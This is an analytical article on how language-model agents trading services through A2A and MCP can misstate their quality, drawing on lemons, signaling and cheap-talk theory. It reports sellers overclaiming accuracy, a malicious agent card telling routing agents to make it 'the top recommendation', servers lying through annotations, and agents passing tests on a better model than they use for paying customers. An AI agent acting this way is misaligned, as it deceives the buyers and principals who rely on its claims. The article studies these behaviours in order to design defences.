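# Misrepresentation and trust collapse in populations of interacting language-model agents

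## What agents buy from one another and what they can misstate

Language-model agents are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks, and they have begun to hand parts of those tasks to one another. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, gives a hypothetical but ordinary example. A planning agent has a contract to review and a budget for the work. It splits up the job and searches a public directory for another agent to summarise the indemnification clauses, which settle who compensates whom for a loss. An agent listing this skill takes the job and within seconds returns a tidy, readable summary, which the planner puts into its final document. The summary is wrong because the hired agent runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably track which party indemnifies which. The summary arrived on time and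 in the right format, so the planner had no reason to check it further.

A buyer agent seeks a service for its principal (the person or company it works for), and a seller agent offers one. Economists have studied markets with badly informed buyers since the 1970s. They worry that when bad sellers can describe their services as good at no expense, buyers discount every description, good sellers earn nothing extra for being good, and trade shrinks or falls in quality. Whether this happens among agents depends on whether sellers profit from false descriptions, whether the practice spreads if they do, and how buyers respond.

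### How one agent finds and calls another

Mittal defines an agent as a language model and a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control logic around the model. A buyer sees neither the model nor the scaffold, and the information it does see depends largely on two open standards.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools such as a database or a weather service. The agent's software requests a list of tools from a server, the language model picks one, and the software sends the call and returns the result. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page that defines a tool. A server may add a display title, icons, an output schema and "annotations" about the tool's behaviour. The current revision is dated 28 July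 2026.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers work that one agent delegates to another. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. In November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). According to the project's own announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), more than 150 organisations back it.

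An A2A seller publishes an "agent card", a small file at a fixed address on its web domain. The buyer fetches and reads the card, authenticates itself and sends a message. The seller can answer at once or open a task, which then moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". The buyer receives a task number, a status and a result, but never sees the seller's tools, memory or model (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The seller reports the status. In the contract case, the task would correctly have ended as "completed", because the seller did finish it. A2A has a state for failed tasks but none for finished tasks with wrong answers.

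Buyers may also find cards through directories. A2A defines no standard interface for these, so companies build their own. According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, Google's registry validates an uploaded card against the A2A specification before indexing its skills for search. This checks only the card's format, so an agent that summarises badly can still pass with a well-formed card. In *ARD Specification*, Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) propose a common search service for agents, partly because agent descriptions "tend to be generic". Their service could also draw on the publisher's identity and patterns of use.

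### What the descriptions leave out

A version 1.0 agent card has 14 fields, eight of them mandatory. Most cover technical details such as endpoints, file formats and authentication. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists four that contain free text for a language model to read: the agent's name, description, provider and skills. Each skill has its own description and may include sample requests. A routing agent reads the skills list when it decides where to send a job, so Ghumare tells developers that the samples are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

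Mittal compared the two protocols in June 2026 and found that both specify how a buyer calls a service but have no field for how well the service works. Mittal sketches a fuller description of the clause summariser: right about 91% of the time on a named and dated benchmark, less accurate past roughly eight thousand tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), running version 3.2 of its model, and valid for thirty days. Without such fields, a reliable seller and an overclaiming one can publish identical cards.

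| What a buyer would want to know | MCP tool definition, July 2026 | A2A agent card, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How to call the service | Input schema | Endpoints, authentication, formats |
| What the service does | Free-text description | Free-text description and skills |
| How often the result is correct | No field | No field |
| On which inputs it fails | No field | No field |
| What evidence supports the claim | No field | No field; an optional signature identifies the publisher |
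| When anyone last tested it | No field; a caching hint only | No field; a version string only |

MCP's July revision, which came out after Mittal's comparison, does not close the gap. Its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists a "freshness hint", but the hint only indicates how long a client may keep its copy of the tool list. A server can still send a newly generated list that describes a tool nobody has tested for a year.

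A valid signature on an agent card shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that the publisher may still have signed a false claim.

MCP's maintainers ran into the same difficulty with annotations, which let a server mark a tool as, for example, read-only. Under the specification, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project wrote on its blog in March that an "untrusted server can lie" by marking a tool as read-only and deleting the user's files anyway. When developers first discussed annotations, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

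Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two annotators judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised an agent named Einstein. Its marketing copy included the claim that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tasks, along with a claim of 94.7% accuracy. The annotators judged only the wording and never ran the agents. They would have labelled a modest, plausible but false claim of skill as benign, and some of the suspicious boasts may be true, so the number of cards that misrepresent their agents could be higher or lower than the 28 flagged.

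The total is small, though the probe could not reach cards in private directories. Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, reports that most of the companies in a series of such reviews publish a card that lists one generic skill and is served by their documentation host. These findings suggest that the open market in agent services was still thin in late 2026, though they don't measure traffic inside companies.

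### Quality, intent and honest error

A seller can misstate its quality or its intentions. For example, it may claim to summarise indemnification clauses correctly nine times in ten, or promise to run a job on its best model and delete the contract afterwards. If it announces one action and takes another, the experimental literature calls this commitment breaking. A single observed action can contradict a stated intention, but one bad summary does not refute a claim to be right nine times in ten. To catch a false claim of quality, a buyer needs many results and a way to grade them.

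Misrepresentation is a statement about one's quality or intended action that the speaker has grounds to know is false. A false statement made without such grounds is an error.

Mittal's list of seven failure types shows that many failures can arise without dishonesty. A seller may crash, or answer too late or not at all, and ordinary software detects both. It may refuse the job, or deliver part of it and say so, which helps the buyer. A job may reach a seller whose skill does not match the real need (misrouting). A seller's reliability may change while its advertisement stays the same, typically because its provider has updated the model (drift). A seller may also return a fluent, well-formed but incorrect result with no sign of doubt. Mittal calls this "confident-wrong" and treats it as the characteristic failure of agent networks, because nothing in the exchange reveals it.

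How often agents give confident but wrong answers is less certain than the paper suggests. Mittal reports no measurements of a live system and bases the claim that such answers are common on benchmark studies from 2022 and 2023, which tested models that are now several generations old.

Confident wrong answers also make misrepresentation hard to distinguish from error. A human translator who advertises fluent Finnish usually knows whether the claim is true, but language models have no comparable access to their own records and judge their own competence poorly. A model that writes its own agent card may claim a skill it lacks as confidently as one it has, so the buyer cannot tell from the wording whether the claim is true.

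The evidence the seller's side held helps distinguish misrepresentation from error. If the provider of the clause summariser tested it, saw half the summaries fail and published the card anyway, that is misrepresentation, whatever the model "believed". If nobody tested it, the false claim is an error, although a provider that expects bad results has a reason not to run the test. A card can also become false by accident when the model changes, and it becomes a misrepresentation once the provider learns that performance has dropped and leaves the card up.

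Whether a seller knows its claim is false affects which remedy will work. A penalty can deter a seller that knows, but one that does not will keep making the claim until somebody tests it. For the buyer in a single trade, the summary is equally wrong either way.

### Services the buyer cannot judge afterwards

Buyers can judge the quality of some services soon after purchase, for example by running code they ordered or waiting a day to check a weather forecast. With a credence service, the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the seller did the right work or charged for the right work. After a car repair, for example, the owner may see that the engine runs but still not know whether it needed the new part.

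The contract summary is close to a credence service. The planner could check it by reading the clauses itself, but then it would have little reason to buy a summary. A mistake in the summary may surface years later in a dispute, or never. Billing is no easier to check. If a seller charges for an hour of an expensive model but uses a cheaper one, the buyer can't see the substitution because A2A keeps each agent's internal workings hidden.

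An agent's answer can be hard to check even when the seller is honest. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon, a cloud data company, put three of its own specialist agents behind A2A. Eon's engineers had built both ends of the exchange and had no reason to distrust either, but they found that the protocol carried too little information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it.

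Buyers can test a service of this kind by sending a task whose answer they already know, which Mittal calls a challenge. This works only for tasks with checkable answers, and a pass today is little evidence of how next month's model will perform. Buyers can also ask a second model, but models that share training data tend to fail on the same inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Errors also accumulate when sellers subcontract. If each of three agents in a chain is right 85% of the time, and their failures are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

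### Three signs of a collapse in trust

Trust collapse is a lasting fall in trade, in the quality of what is traded, or in the weight buyers give to messages, because the parties no longer believe one another. Researchers can measure these separately by counting completed deals, grading what sellers deliver, or changing a seller's message to see whether the buyer's choice changes. A brief fall doesn't count as a collapse, nor does a fall in trade with another cause, such as a buyer deciding to do the work in-house.

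The signs need not appear together. Agents can stop relying on one another's messages and still trade. For example, an MCP client that ignores every annotation from unknown servers, as the specification advises on a cautious reading, can still call their tools behind technical safeguards. Trade can fall while quality rises, if buyers abandon open directories for a short list of sellers they have tested. Quality can also fall without a drop in trade, as in Mittal's economic model, where sellers can stop paying for reliability without leaving the market.

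In the contract case, none of the three measures of trust has to change. The planner believed the card, bought the service and received bad work, but it never found out the work was bad, so it will buy again on the same terms. Buyers can suffer a great deal of harm before any measure of trust changes, especially in credence services. Steady trade in an experiment therefore doesn't show that buyers are getting what they pay for.

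### What each kind of evidence can bear

Economic theory can identify the conditions under which an agent gains from a false claim and prove what follows from them. It cannot establish how large the gains and losses are, or whether real agents respond to them as the model's players do. Mittal's simulation has the same limit. It uses no language model, and Mittal set every seller's reliability by hand, so the simulation illustrates the argument but does not test it.

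Online hiring is a market where persuasive text suddenly became easy to produce and real money was at stake. But the sellers were people, most of whom had a single identity and a career to protect, whereas an agent's provider can open a new account in minutes.

In a controlled experiment, unlike in field data, the experimenter can tell the seller agent its true quality, so a false claim is misrepresentation and not error. But the setting is artificial, the wording of the instructions may drive the result, and the models tested go out of date within months. Population models can track a deceptive strategy over thousands of rounds, but whether it spreads depends heavily on the payoffs and imitation rule the modeller chooses.

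Observing agents in use avoids these artificial conditions but is also incomplete. Researchers can read hundreds of agent cards without learning how the agents behave, and they hear only about incidents that somebody noticed, so a fluent but wrong summary that nobody checks goes unreported.

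## Why free text can make false claims pay

Economists worked out most of the theory of self-description between 1970 and 1982, in papers about used cars, job applicants and experts who advise decision-makers. The papers differ mainly in what the better-informed side can say and how much money and effort that takes. Language models have reduced both for nearly everyone, so these results give a first answer to when a false claim benefits whoever makes it.

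### Hidden quality in a used-car market

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), modelled a market in which owners know the quality of their cars and buyers know only the average. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of p/2, which buyers value at 0.75p. This is below the price whatever p is, so nobody buys.

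Trade fails in this model because buyers cannot tell the cars apart, even though sellers make no claims at all. Akerlof also argued that the harm from dishonest sellers exceeds the losses of the buyers they cheat, because their presence drives out honest trade. In the example, the lost trade would have been worth half a unit per car.

If buyers valued each car at more than twice what its owner did, the same reasoning would end with every car sold instead of a collapse.

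### A proposal that only good sellers will write

A good seller can sometimes stand out by doing something that a bad seller would find too expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as the example. Less productive workers produce 1, and y units of education cost them y. More productive workers produce 2, and the same education costs them y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. If y* lies between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find the education worth its cost. This confirms the employers' belief that educated workers produce more, even though education in this example teaches nothing useful. The signal works because education costs less productive workers more. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

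The same logic applies to a market for contract summaries with two kinds of seller. A good summary is worth 10 to the buyer and costs 6 to produce, and a bad one is worth 2 and costs 1. Buyers compete, so they pay what they expect a summary to be worth. A seller may write a detailed proposal before bidding starts. A good seller already understands the contract, so a convincing proposal costs it 1. To write one, a bad seller would have to pay more than 8 for the understanding it lacks.

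Buyers pay 10 to a seller with a convincing proposal and 2 to a seller without one. A good seller that writes one earns 10 − 6 − 1 = 3. A bad seller that doesn't write one earns 2 − 1 = 1. Writing one would cost the bad seller more than 8, so it would earn less than 10 − 1 − 8 = 1. Imitation is unprofitable only if it costs more than 8 because that is the gap between the two prices. Economists call this a separating outcome because good and bad sellers send different messages.

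Separation can leave both groups worse off than if nobody could signal. In Spence's example, when half the workers are less productive, employers without a signal would pay everyone 1.5. With the signal, the more productive workers keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education, and the others get 1.

### When the proposal costs nothing

Suppose a language model now writes an equally convincing proposal for either kind of seller, free of charge. The proposal has become cheap talk, which means a message that is free to send, binds no one and cannot be checked when it is received. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, why such messages carry no information in a market like this one. All sellers want the higher price, so if one message brought a better price than another, every seller would send it, and it would no longer distinguish one kind of seller from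 the other. Economists call this a pooling outcome. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, report a similar loss of signal value in online hiring.

Buyers now offer every seller the same price. If a share q of sellers is good, that price is 10q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 8q. The table gives the results for markets where 40% and 60% of sellers are good. Total surplus is what the summaries are worth to buyers minus all costs of producing and advertising them. Since buyers pay the expected value, all of the surplus goes to sellers.

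| Market | Price | Good seller's profit | Bad seller's profit | Total surplus per 100 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% good, costly proposals | 10 with a proposal, 2 without | 3 | 1 | 40 × 3 + 60 × 1 = 180 |
| 40% good, free proposals | 5.2, then 2 | −0.8, so it leaves | 4.2, then 1 | 60 × 1 = 60 |
| 60% good, costly proposals | 10 with a proposal, 2 without | 3 | 1 | 60 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 220 |
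| 60% good, free proposals | 6.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 5.8 = 280 |

In the 40% market, a price of 5.2 doesn't cover a good seller's cost of 6. Good sellers leave, buyers realise that only bad ones remain, and the price falls to 2. Two-thirds of the surplus disappears. In the 60% market, good sellers still make a small profit at 6.8 and stay. Total surplus rises by 60, the amount the sixty good sellers used to spend on proposals. Proposals lost all their information in both markets, but trade collapsed only in the one where the share of good sellers, q, was below one half, the point at which the price of 2 + 8q equals their cost of 6.

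The gain in the 60% market is unevenly spread. Good sellers' profit falls from 3 to 0.8, while bad sellers' rises from 1 to 5.8. Buyers break even on average, but six in ten gain 3.2 and the other four lose 4.8. Good sellers would be better off with free proposals only if more than seven in eight sellers were good.

A false claim is profitable only while enough good sellers stay in the market to keep the price up. In the 60% market, a bad seller gets 6.8 by calling itself good and would get 2 if it admitted to being bad, so the lie earns it 4.8. It gains this even though buyers have already discounted every claim and are not fooled on average. In the 40% market, the same lie ends up earning nothing, because the good sellers leave and the price falls to 2.

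The 60% market could also fail if buyers expect only bad sellers. They would then offer 2, good sellers would stay away, and the expectation would come true. But one buyer could prevent this by offering 6.5, which would attract both good and bad sellers, whose summaries are worth 6.8 on average. This kind of failure should therefore last only where buyers cannot set their own prices.

If costs fall without reaching zero, the outcome can be worse than at either extreme. Suppose proposals vary in length, and each page used to cost a good seller 1 and a bad seller slightly more than 8, so that one page was enough to deter imitators. A writing tool cuts these costs to 0.5 and 2. Good sellers must now write just over four pages to deter imitators, which costs them about 2, twice what they paid before. Total surplus in the 60% market falls from 220 to about 160. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*,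 Vaccari (2026) proves more generally that when companies sell AI assistance to applicants, easier imitation raises the standard that able applicants must reach. The extra effort can outweigh what the tool saves, even when employers still learn everyone's ability.

In the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026), applicants' access to generative AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, so theory alone doesn't settle the direction of the effect on accuracy.

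### When sellers choose their quality

The calculations so far assume that a seller's quality is fixed. But a provider of agents can decide each month whether to pay for the better model and the extra checking.

When proposals were costly, a seller that could choose its model had a reason to pay for the better one, because good sellers earned 3 and bad ones earned 1. When proposals are free, a good seller in the 60% market earns 0.8, but would earn 5.8 if it switched to the cheap model and kept its description. One seller's switch barely moves the price, so every good seller has the same incentive. Once ten of the sixty good sellers have switched, half the market is bad, the price is 6, and the remaining good sellers earn nothing. If one more switches, the others must also switch or leave the market.

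If they all follow, the market ends with a hundred bad sellers, a price of 2 and a total surplus of 100, down from 280. If all hundred had been good, the price would have been 10 and each seller would have earned 4 instead of 1. No single seller gains by staying good, even though sellers as a group lose by switching.

The 60% market therefore survives only while something besides price keeps good sellers from lowering their quality. Doing so may be slow or expensive, or a seller may fear for its reputation. Human skill changes slowly, so a market of people might stay above the threshold for years, but an agent's provider can replace the model behind an agent card in minutes without changing the card.

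Even the costly proposal protects quality only if the seller then does the work to the same standard. A capable seller could write a convincing proposal for 1 and then run the job on the cheap model, earning 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 instead of 3. Workers in Spence's model cannot do this because their productivity is fixed. A costly signal can prove that a seller is able to do good work, but buyers of agent services also need to know whether it will.

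### Mittal's model of agent advertising

Mittal applies this reasoning to agent cards and tool descriptions. High-type sellers complete tasks correctly with probability r_H, and low-type sellers with probability r_L. Buyers see only a seller's advertisement. They reward the seller with a "trust price", B, which combines fees and volume of work and rises with how reliable they believe the seller is. The gain from overclaiming, g, is B(r_H) − B(r_L), the extra reward a low type would get by passing as a high type.

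In Theorem 1, Mittal proves that when advertisements are free and unverified, no equilibrium separates the types of seller. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by acting differently and buyers' beliefs fit what sellers do. If two advertisements led buyers to different beliefs, any seller using the less favourable one could switch to the other at no cost and earn more, so this would not be an equilibrium. All sellers must therefore receive the price for average reliability. In a corollary, sellers also choose their quality. If becoming a high type costs anything and buyers cannot see the difference, no seller pays for it, and the market's reliability falls to r_L.

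Mittal concludes in the main text that such a market has "a single stable outcome, and it is the bad one", but the appendix supports a weaker claim. If sellers' quality is fixed and the average price is at least what high-quality sellers could earn elsewhere, those sellers stay, as in the 60% market. The stronger conclusion holds only if sellers can choose their quality and buyers never learn enough afterwards to reward high quality.

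Theorem 2 adds a credential, such as a passed test, that costs a high type c_H and a low type c_H + c. A separating equilibrium exists if and only if c_H ≤ g < c_H + c. If c_H = 0, the condition becomes c > g, so overclaiming stops once its expected cost, c, exceeds its gain, g.

The contract market fits this condition, with g equal to 10 − 2 = 8 and c_H equal to 1. So c must exceed 7, which puts a bad seller's total cost above 8, as before. But a good seller with production costs of 6 will leave rather than pay more than 4 for a credential, a stricter limit than the 8 that Theorem 2 would allow. Even when the condition holds, separation could fail because buyers could go on treating all sellers alike if they don't take an unexpected credential as a sign of quality. Mittal rules this out with a standard extra assumption about how buyers interpret such a credential.

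Mittal describes the typical overclaim that motivates the theorems as an honest report of a mistaken belief, but the sellers in the model know their own type and overclaim for profit. The theorems therefore apply more naturally to misrepresentation than to error.

Mittal reports only a simulation, with no measurements of real agents. The simulation uses chosen reliabilities of 0.55 and 0.92, and half the sellers start out having invested in quality. With free advertisements, reliability falls to 0.55 within a few rounds. When imitation costs 1.5 times the gain, buyers obtain a reliability close to 0.92. The outcome switches exactly where the cost of imitation, c, equals the gain, g, as the theorems predict.

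#### Ways to raise the cost of overclaiming

Mittal proposes a "trust layer" above the existing protocols, made up of tests, a record of past results (reputation), and fuller descriptions that point to evidence. The evidence matters more than the extra detail, because a seller can write "91% accurate" as easily as "accurate", but a link to a test that others can repeat is harder to fake.

Testing every seller would be expensive for each buyer, so Mittal proposes that an independent attester test each seller once and publish a signed transcript for everyone. To keep attesters honest, the transcript should let others rerun the test, and attesters should log their results publicly and post a bond that they forfeit if they inflate them. Buyers can also compare an attester's predictions with the work they receive. Mittal concedes that a seller and an attester can still profit from collusion before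 buyers notice, that a public log won't reveal a biased choice of test questions, and that some skills have no cheap, repeatable test.

A seller might also post a warrant, a deposit that it forfeits if its claim proves false, but the deposit may need to be large. Suppose buyers in the contract market check one job in four and the seller forfeits the deposit whenever a checked answer is wrong. With Mittal's simulated reliabilities, a bad seller is wrong 45% of the time and loses the deposit on about 11% of jobs. The deposit must be above 71, seven times the fee, for its expected loss to exceed the gain of 8. A good seller, wrong 8% of the time, would lose about 1.4 per job to honest mistakes. It would still make a profit, but many small providers could not tie up that much money.

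#### Errors along a chain

Hidden quality does more harm when sellers subcontract. The chain of three 85% agents, for example, is right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85) if their errors are independent. At the reliabilities in Mittal's simulation, a chain of three high types succeeds about 78% of the time and a chain of three low types about 17%, although a single low type succeeds more than half the time. A check at each step that catches and corrects half of the agent's errors would make each step in the 85% chain 92.5% reliable and the whole chain about 79% reliable.

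Without assuming that the agents fail independently, the chain of agents that are each right 85% of the time could be right anywhere from 55% of the time, if no two fail on the same job, to 85%, if they always fail together. Shared weaknesses therefore make a chain more reliable than multiplying the accuracies suggests, although they also make a second opinion less useful.

### Buyers can read and test cheaply too

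Language models also reduce the effort of reading descriptions. Gans (2024), in *How will Generative AI impact Communication?*, models the effort of both senders and readers and finds that generative AI generally improves communication when the problem is getting attention, but may make it worse when the problem is telling good senders from bad ones. The contract market has the second problem. If good and bad sellers post the same text, a buyer agent that reads a thousand cards learns no more about the sellers' quality than one that reads a single card. In practice, bad sellers may make mistakes that a careful reader notices, but better writing tools make such mistakes rarer.

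Comparing sellers helps more when there is something besides text to compare. An abstract in RePEc's *nep-ain New Economics Papers* (February 2026) reports that language models rated people's performance much more accurately than human raters did when the signals of performance were noisy but objective. Without clear objective standards, and when rating people one at a time, the models reproduced the familiar patterns of human raters. A buyer agent with a log of graded jobs could therefore be a good judge, though the cards alone don't provide one. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) studies markets in which buyers have some direct but imperfect knowledge of quality, which is probably closer to agent markets than the assumption that buyers know nothing.

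Testing challenges the pessimistic result more seriously because it supplies information that sellers cannot write themselves. Suppose a perfect test exists and good sellers return to take it, making up 40% of the market. A buyer must then test 2.5 sellers on average to find a good one. A good summary is worth 4 more than it costs to produce, so testing is worthwhile if each test costs less than 1.6. If only 10% of sellers were good, the buyer would need ten tests on average, and each would have to cost less than 0.4. Cheap testing can therefore restore a market that free text has ruined, but finding a good seller costs more as the share of good sellers falls.

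Real tests are imperfect, and Mittal's estimate of how much testing is needed looks too low. The estimate is at most one extra test task for each new pairing of seller and type of job, but a single task would let through 55% of sellers that are right only 55% of the time. If buyers instead set ten tasks and require at least eight correct answers, about 96% of sellers that are right 92% of the time pass, and about 10% of those that are right 55% of the time do. In the 40% market, a seller that passes then has about an 87% chance of being good, which raises its price to roughly 8.9 and brings good sellers back. This takes ten graded tasks instead of one, unless buyers share results. A seller that recognises a test could also route it to a better model than the one it uses for paying customers.

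### When both sides want the buyer to know

Cheap talk is useless in the contract market because every seller wants the same response from the buyer. Often, though, sellers want different responses. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, with a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would be bored in the undemanding job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding one with low ability, she tells Rayco the truth. Rayco has no reason to doubt her, because a mistake would hurt them both. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing from what she says.

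*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that talk can carry rough information when the two sides' interests partly overlap. The informed side divides the range of possible facts into bands and reports only which band contains the truth. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more informative the reports can be.

A seller with a reason to exaggerate can still make credible statements if they are rough enough. Suppose a seller agent knows how much computing a job needs, with any amount from $0 to $100 equally likely. The buyer wants to spend exactly that amount, the seller wants it to spend $10 more, and each wants spending to be as close as possible to its preferred figure. If the buyer believed exact figures, the seller would add $10 every time, so exact figures cannot be trusted. But the seller can credibly say "small job" for needs below $30 and "large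 job" for needs above that. The buyer responds with the middle of each band, $15 or $65. A seller whose job needs $20 would ideally like $30 spent on it, and $15 is closer to that than $65, so it truthfully says "small job". If the seller wanted $25 or more above the buyer's ideal, even a two-band report would not be credible. Crawford and Sobel's theorem on such bands still stands, though Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one.

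Comparisons can also be credible where absolute claims are not. Sobel's survey describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender with several independent qualities can sometimes credibly rank them, even when it could not credibly state the level of any one. An agent that says it is better at summarising contracts than at drafting them gives up drafting work to win summarising work. Under the right conditions it has no reason to reverse the order, although a buyer still doesn't know whether it does either job well.

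Some overlap of interests "exists more often than one might think", according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), and it is common in agent markets. A seller that cannot open a certain file format gains little from saying it can, because the job will fail at once and the seller may not get paid. This suggests that technical claims in agent cards will stay believable while claims about quality lose their meaning. Payment by results would also give sellers a reason to be honest about quality, but only where buyers can judge the results, which they cannot do for a credence service.

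When a speaker and listener have overlapping interests, informative talk is possible but not guaranteed. Farrell and Rabin point out that there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker, knowing this, says anything. They consider that outcome absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They also note that people lie less than game theory suggests they should. Experiments have to test whether this is also true of language models.

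### Claims that buyers can check

If sellers can prove their quality or stay silent, but cannot lie, theory predicts that buyers will learn every seller's quality. Lecture notes from MIT describe this full-disclosure principle as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. Sobel sets out the reasoning, which Grossman and Milgrom developed around 1981. The best seller proves its quality because silence would group it with worse ones. The best of those still silent then has the same reason to speak, and so on down to the worst, whose silence reveals its quality.

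In the contract market, free and reliable proof would restore prices of 10 and 2 without spending on proposals. Total surplus in the 40% market would be 40 × 4 + 60 × 1 = 220, compared with 180 under costly proposals and 60 under free text. Sellers that could choose their quality would also have reason to choose the good service, which would earn them 4 instead of 1.

This works only if buyers treat silence as a bad sign. Today's agent cards have no standard field for test results, so good sellers are usually as silent as bad ones, and a buyer that rejected every silent seller would have few left to hire. Even an optional field for evidence could start the process if buyers expected good sellers to fill it in.

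Selective proof can also mislead. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can demonstrate a certain level of skill by playing but cannot prove that they aren't capable of more. A seller of agent services is tempted to overstate its ability instead, and can do so by running a benchmark twenty times and publishing only the best result. The transcript would be authentic but misleading. Many claims also fall between cheap talk and proof, because a seller can falsify them but faces consequences for doing so, such as a legal penalty. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyzes these intermediate cases, in which a claim's credibility depends on how severe the consequences of lying are.

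More capacity to verify can leave buyers less informed. In one part of Vaccari's model, a single company sells AI assistance to job applicants, while employers, who are the buyers here, also demand evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. Raising the minimum capacity for such trials can lead the company to stop helping able applicants prove their ability and start helping less able ones blend in with them. Employers then know less than they did before.

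## When the fear of losing a reputation keeps a seller honest

A seller that hopes for more work can lose by cheating, even if nobody can check its claims in advance. In the contract market, where a good summary costs 6 to produce and a bad one 1, a trusted seller that charges 10 earns 4 on an honest job and 9 if it secretly uses the cheap model, so cheating gains it 5 once. If buyers find out and from then on pay only 2, the price of a bad summary, the seller earns 1 instead of 4 on every later job, a loss of 3 each time.

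The discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of profit due next period, determines how much those later losses matter. At a discount factor of 0.95, losing 3 every period from the next one on is equivalent to losing 57 now, which outweighs a gain of 5. Honesty is more profitable at any discount factor above 0.625. A low discount factor can reflect impatience or a high chance that trade will soon end. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the distinction makes little mathematical difference.

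But buyers have to notice the bad work. If they catch only some bad summaries, the seller's expected loss is 57 times the chance of discovery, which falls below 5 once buyers catch fewer than about one in eleven. Buyers of a credence service may not catch even that many.

### A known last job

Repeated trade can also fail to keep a seller honest when both sides know when it will end. Suppose a buyer and a seller know they will trade exactly ten times, and the buyer learns after each job whether the work was good. On the tenth job the seller has no future business to protect, so it uses the cheap model and saves 5. The buyer foresees this and offers only 2. On the ninth job, both know that the buyer will offer 2 for the tenth however good the ninth is. Honest work on the ninth job therefore earns no later reward, so the seller again uses the cheap model and the buyer again offers 2. The same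 reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first. The seller earns 1 on each of the ten bad jobs, for a total of 10, instead of the 40 it would have earned from ten honest jobs.

Game theorists call this argument backward induction. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains a short, similar proof for a game in which agents decide whether to help one another and helping lowers the helper's own payoff. If the agents know when the game will end, the only equilibrium that holds at every stage is one in which nobody ever helps.

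The argument works only if each side is certain that the other will reason this way, and stays certain even after several honest jobs that the reasoning ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. A 1982 result by Kreps and colleagues, which it also describes, may explain why. If a player thinks the other might return cooperation for cooperation, both may cooperate until near the end. In the contract market, a calculating seller could profit from passing as an honest one, and would put off cheating until the final jobs. There are also equilibria with very little cooperation, so the result doesn't guarantee honesty.

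The more realistic danger for agent markets is probably a seller that knows its last job is coming when its buyers don't. A provider that plans to retire an agent next month can keep charging 10 for work worth 2. If the provider could sell the agent's account, it might stay honest to the end to preserve the value of the account's reputation. But in economic models of trade in reputations, good reputations also pass from more skilled to less skilled sellers, which makes a reputation less informative.

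### Starting again under a new account

A seller can also escape its record through an identity reset, in which it abandons the account and returns under a new one. In the simplest case, cheating pays when the one-time gain, less the cost of a new identity, exceeds the profit lost while rebuilding. If a trusted seller earns a profit of π each period, earns nothing during n periods of rebuilding, and has a discount factor of δ, then the lost profit is

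π × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) = πδ(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ).

In one example, a seller earns a profit of 10 a period, has a discount factor of 0.95 and can get a new identity for almost nothing. The seller loses about 43 in discounted profit if rebuilding its reputation takes 5 periods, and about 175 if it takes 50. Cheating for a gain of 100 is therefore profitable only in the first case, and it stops being profitable when rebuilding takes about 15 periods. Even if the reputation never recovers, the seller loses only 190, so a seller that can gain more than 190 by cheating will do so however slowly trust returns.

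Slow rebuilding deters cheats, but it burdens honest newcomers just as much. If buyers trusted a new seller at once, it could expect profits worth 200. If it first had to work for 50 periods without profit, its expected profits would be worth about 15, and any honest provider with set-up costs above 15 would stay away.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that some such loss is unavoidable when identities are free. In its model, a large population meets in random pairs each period. If both players cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the past actions of every account, and newcomers replace a fixed share of the players each period.

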